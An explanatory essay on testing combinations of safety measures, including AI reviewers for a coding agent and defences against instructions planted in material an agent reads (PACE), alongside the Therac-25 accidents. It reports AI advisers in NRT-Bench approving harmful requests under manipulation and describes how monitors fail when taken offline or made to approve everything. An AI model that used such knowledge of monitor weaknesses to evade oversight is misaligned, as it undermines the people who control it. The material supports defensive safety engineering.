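Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than refusals (8.5) or the rewritten text (10.2), although they write that it brought the largest gain.

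Those contributions also depend on the order of the steps. Each part gets credit only for what it adds to the earlier parts, so moral education might have done much more if it had come first. No step has the refusals and moral education without the filter, so filtering could still be doing harm in the full recipe. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) has a similar problem with order. It attributes the largest gain to a guard on the user's input, which raised successful defences from 32.4 to 45.1 per cent, but that guard was also the first one added.

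Average results may not show what a part is for. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) removed the parts of a safety method one by one and tested each version under 48 conditions. Removing one part had little effect on the average rate of successful attacks but raised the rate in the worst condition. If most of the harm comes from rare disasters, the worst condition may matter more than the average.

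### When parts hide each other's effects

*PACE* (2026) tested every combination of three safeguards for an AI agent that uses tools. The attacks were instructions planted in material the agent reads. *Path confinement* cuts the routes by which untrusted or private data could reach a harmful action. A *permission check* asks whether the user's request authorised what the action would do. *Adaptation* changes an action just before it runs, for example by making it read-only. These are the results on one of the test sets:

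| Safeguards switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path confinement | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check | 0% | 64.6% |
| Adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Path confinement and permission check | 0% | 65.2% |
| Path confinement and adaptation | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check and adaptation | 0% | 66.2% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% |

Removing both path confinement and the permission check let a third of the attacks through. If the testers had removed only one part at a time from the full scheme, no attack would have succeeded, and every part would have looked unnecessary.

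Removing one safeguard at a time would also have been misleading about the permission check's effect on usefulness. As the only safeguard, the check lowers the usefulness score by 12 points. But removing it from the full scheme cuts the score from 67.2 to 13.6 per cent, because there it mostly repairs damage that path confinement causes.

This makes path confinement the obvious part to drop. The other two safeguards matched the full scheme on eight of the ten attack measures, although on two of those no attack succeeded even without safeguards. The exceptions were two small groups of web-browsing attacks, where dropping path confinement let through 8.3 and 16.7 per cent of them. Those percentages fit groups of 12, so the evidence for keeping path confinement may be only three attacks. *PACE* concludes that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own.

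### Harmless alone, harmful together

Parts can also be harmless alone but cause trouble together. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs normally produced a brief false touchdown signal when they unfolded, and its software correctly shut down the engines when it received a touchdown signal. Together, these behaviors shut down the engines during the descent, and the spacecraft crashed. The changes in the GPT-4o update combined badly in much the same way.

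To measure an interaction between two safeguards, testers need the failure rate in four versions:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither.

The result is zero if each safeguard changes the rate by the same amount whether or not the other is present. A positive result means the two safeguards together do worse than you would expect from their separate results.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for AI models running a simulated nuclear control room while someone tries to mislead them. The safeguards were a set of guardrails and an AI safety adviser. The table shows how often the plant lost a critical safety function, starting from normal operation.

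| Safeguards | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Interaction, in points | −11.1 | +14.7 |

With Claude Haiku, each safeguard seems to help alone, but the two together seem to do harm. Each figure comes from only about 72 sessions, though, so differences of 5 or 10 points could easily be luck. In a second scenario, which began with an accident, the pair did no worse than the adviser alone. The contrast between 1.4 and 43.1 per cent is much less likely to be luck. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators, and in the logs Claude Haiku's adviser approved many requests that GPT's adviser vetoed. The company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind the agent or the reviewer.

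### Sixteen runs instead of thirty-two

Suppose the company has five safeguards: the reviewer (A), fixed rules (B), trial runs on a disposable copy (C), a person's approval for large deletions (D) and a limit on retries (E). Each can be on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of the scheme. There are also 10 pairs of safeguards that might interact.

The company can estimate the effect of each safeguard and each pair by testing only half of the versions, if it chooses the right half. For example, it can test the versions with an even number of safeguards: one with none, ten with two and five with four. Each safeguard is then on in 8 runs and off in 8, and each of the four on/off combinations of any pair appears in 4 runs. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* uses a design of this kind for a chemical experiment with five factors and a limit of 16 runs.

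The half design saves trials because it uses every run in every estimate. With 500 test commands per version, it takes 8,000 trials and compares 4,000 with the reviewer to 4,000 without it. If the company divided the same 8,000 trials evenly among the full scheme and five ablations, each comparison would have only about 1,333 trials on each side.

The disadvantage is that the combined effect of three safeguards looks the same as the combined effect of the other two. If A, B and C cause trouble only when all three are present, testers may wrongly blame the combination of D and E. Designs with even fewer runs can confuse the effect of a pair with that of a single safeguard, as JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains.

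Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give some reason to think that three-way interactions seldom matter. In a NASA application, 67 per cent of failures needed only one input value to trigger them. Testing all pairs of values would have triggered 93 per cent, and testing all trios 98 per cent. But these were combinations of inputs to ordinary software, which may behave differently from combinations of safeguards. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing only pairs can miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults, or more.

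If the company only wants to find pairs that reliably break something, six runs are enough: one with no safeguards, then ADE, ABE, ABC, BCD and CDE. Every pair appears at least once with both on, both off, and each on without the other. These runs can expose a crash but are too few to estimate interactions.

### Breaking a safeguard on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the rest of the system responds. The company's engineers could do this on a disposable copy by taking the reviewer offline, delaying its answers, making it approve everything, or making it return nonsense. For each fault, they would check whether another layer stops a planted harmful command, whether anyone gets an alert, and whether work restarts properly afterwards. Nonsense answers are worth including because invalid data defeated the safeguard on AWS's support site.

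This method finds only the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to inject. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Canadian company AECL used it on the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients. After an overdose in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch and wired in the errors it thought the switch had produced. It found weaknesses in how the computer checked the position of a turntable that held parts of the beam equipment. AECL fixed them and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

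But AECL had never reproduced the accident, and Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably in the software. Four more patients received overdoses.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

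(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p.

By the *rule of three*, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one failure occurs. *PACE* reports that none of 30 adaptive attacks succeeded, which by this rule still allows a success rate of up to 10 per cent. The paper's own, slightly more cautious method gives 11.4 per cent.

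Testing for rare harms can take an impractical number of trials. In the reactor example, the simple channel would make a catastrophe more likely if more than about 1 in 100 of its false shutdowns led to one. Ruling that out by experience would take 300 false shutdowns, or 300 years at one a year, so an assessor has to rely on simulation and analysis. By contrast, the coding agent takes 3 million actions in three days, enough in principle to show that fewer than 1 in a million does harm. But this works only if someone notices any harm, and a published password may go unnoticed for months.

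Showing that an added part helps is harder still. Suppose a scheme fails once in 1,000 trials and a new part would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 47,000 trials with the part and 47,000 without it. The safer the scheme already is, the more trials it takes to show that another part helps. Testers can reduce the number by running the same cases through both versions, or by switching off other layers on a disposable copy so that failures become more common. The second method shows what the part can catch, but not how much of that the other layers would have caught anyway.

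### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

A part's benefit can be hard to detect, so removing every part without a measured benefit would be dangerous. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

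Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive radiation overdoses. Three died from the overdoses, two in Tyler, Texas, and one in Yakima, Washington. A fourth, in Hamilton, Ontario, died of cancer but would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

The fault at Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays needed a beam about 100 times as strong because metal parts in its path absorbed most of it. The operator sometimes typed "x" by mistake and corrected it to "e". If the correction came quickly enough, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray settings. On 21 March 1986, a patient due to receive 180 rads probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The screen showed an underdose and a code the manual didn't explain.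 The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed the key to continue. Three weeks later, the same fault killed another patient.

More than 500 patients had received treatment at Tyler over the previous two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only an accident rate above about 1 in 170 patients. Even that bound holds only if later treatments resembled earlier ones, but the operator had become faster with practice.

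The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. Leveson and Turner explain that the error had been only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

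Those circuits were preventing accidents, but nobody had counted the blown fuses as successes. Before Borger's discovery, a reviewer would have seen frequent interruptions and no accidents, which looks like a good reason to remove the circuits. Engineers should therefore find out why an interlock acted each time before they remove it. If the harm it might let through is tolerable, they can also turn off its ability to stop anything and have it keep recording what it would have stopped. That would be reasonable for some of the coding agent's commands but not for a radiation beam.

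AECL eventually added an independent check on the turntable and a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerous pulse. The second Yakima overdose had come from a different software error, in which the program skipped its turntable check on every 256th pass. A hardware interlock can guard against both errors even if nobody has found them. This protection is weaker if the interlock itself depends on software. Leveson says in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that the remaining hardware backups often do.

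### Alternatives to another part

The company can avoid some of these tests by removing the hazard instead of adding the extra part. It could give the agent invented customer records to work on. This would protect the real ones completely, but the agent still needs real records for some repairs.

It could also limit what the agent may do. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can propose only fixed types of action, which the business's own software checks and carries out. Such limits still need testing. The paper reports that its safety layers help collectively but leaves switching them off one by one to future work, so it isn't clear which are worth keeping.

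A third option is to put the most important guarantee in a part small enough to check completely. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this principle *economy of mechanism*, meaning that a design should be as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that normal use seldom reveals a hole in a protection system, because normal users don't try to do forbidden things. Somebody therefore has to inspect the system line by line, which is practical only if it is small. The simple reactor channel had a similar advantage over the complex one.

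Leveson credits simple mechanical devices and physical isolation with preventing accidental nuclear detonations, even in serious accidents involving the weapons. Leveson also accepts that making a system simple enough can mean giving up functions its owners want, and recommends better methods of analysis for the complexity that remains.

The company could write its limit on large deletions as a short program that requires a person's approval to delete more than 100 records. An engineer could read the whole program in an afternoon, which nobody can do with an AI reviewer. But the program wouldn't detect a password in a public file, so the company may still want the reviewer for harms it can't define as exactly.

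### A decision record for the reviewer

Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody reverses a decision by accident. The record also makes it easier to remove a part deliberately, because the next engineer can check whether the reasons for it still apply.

In the invented record below, the company has installed the deletion limit, which prevents 4 of the 10 harmful actions a day. The reviewer includes the slower second check discussed earlier, so it makes about 47 false stops a day. These cost an average of £11 each, including the occasional expensive one, or about £517 a day in total. If an average harm costs £5,000, the reviewer has to prevent about one harm every ten days to pay for itself.

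| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the reviewer, with its second check. Do not buy a second reviewer. |
| Harm | Lost customer data and published passwords |
| Simpler options | The deletion limit prevents 4 of 10 harmful actions a day but can't recognise passwords. |
| Case for it | It stops about 4.8 of the remaining 6. It pays if the average harm costs more than about £110. |
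| Evidence | Engineers ran 500 harmful commands on a disposable copy. With the deletion limit alone, 300 got through. With the reviewer as well, 60 did. |
| Fault tests | The deletion limit held with the reviewer offline, slow, approving everything and returning nonsense. Nobody got an alert when it approved everything, so a planted command now checks for this every hour. |
| Gaps in the evidence | Emergencies, and commands written to fool the reviewer. It caught all 50 planted passwords, but its true miss rate could still be 6 per cent. |
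| Owner | The head of the platform team, who receives the alerts and may switch the reviewer off |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner if the agent, the reviewer or the deletion limit changes, or if the four signs suggest a misread problem |
| Condition for removal | It prevents fewer than one harm every ten days for three months, the other layers stop the same test commands without it, and the owner can explain what its past stops were for. |
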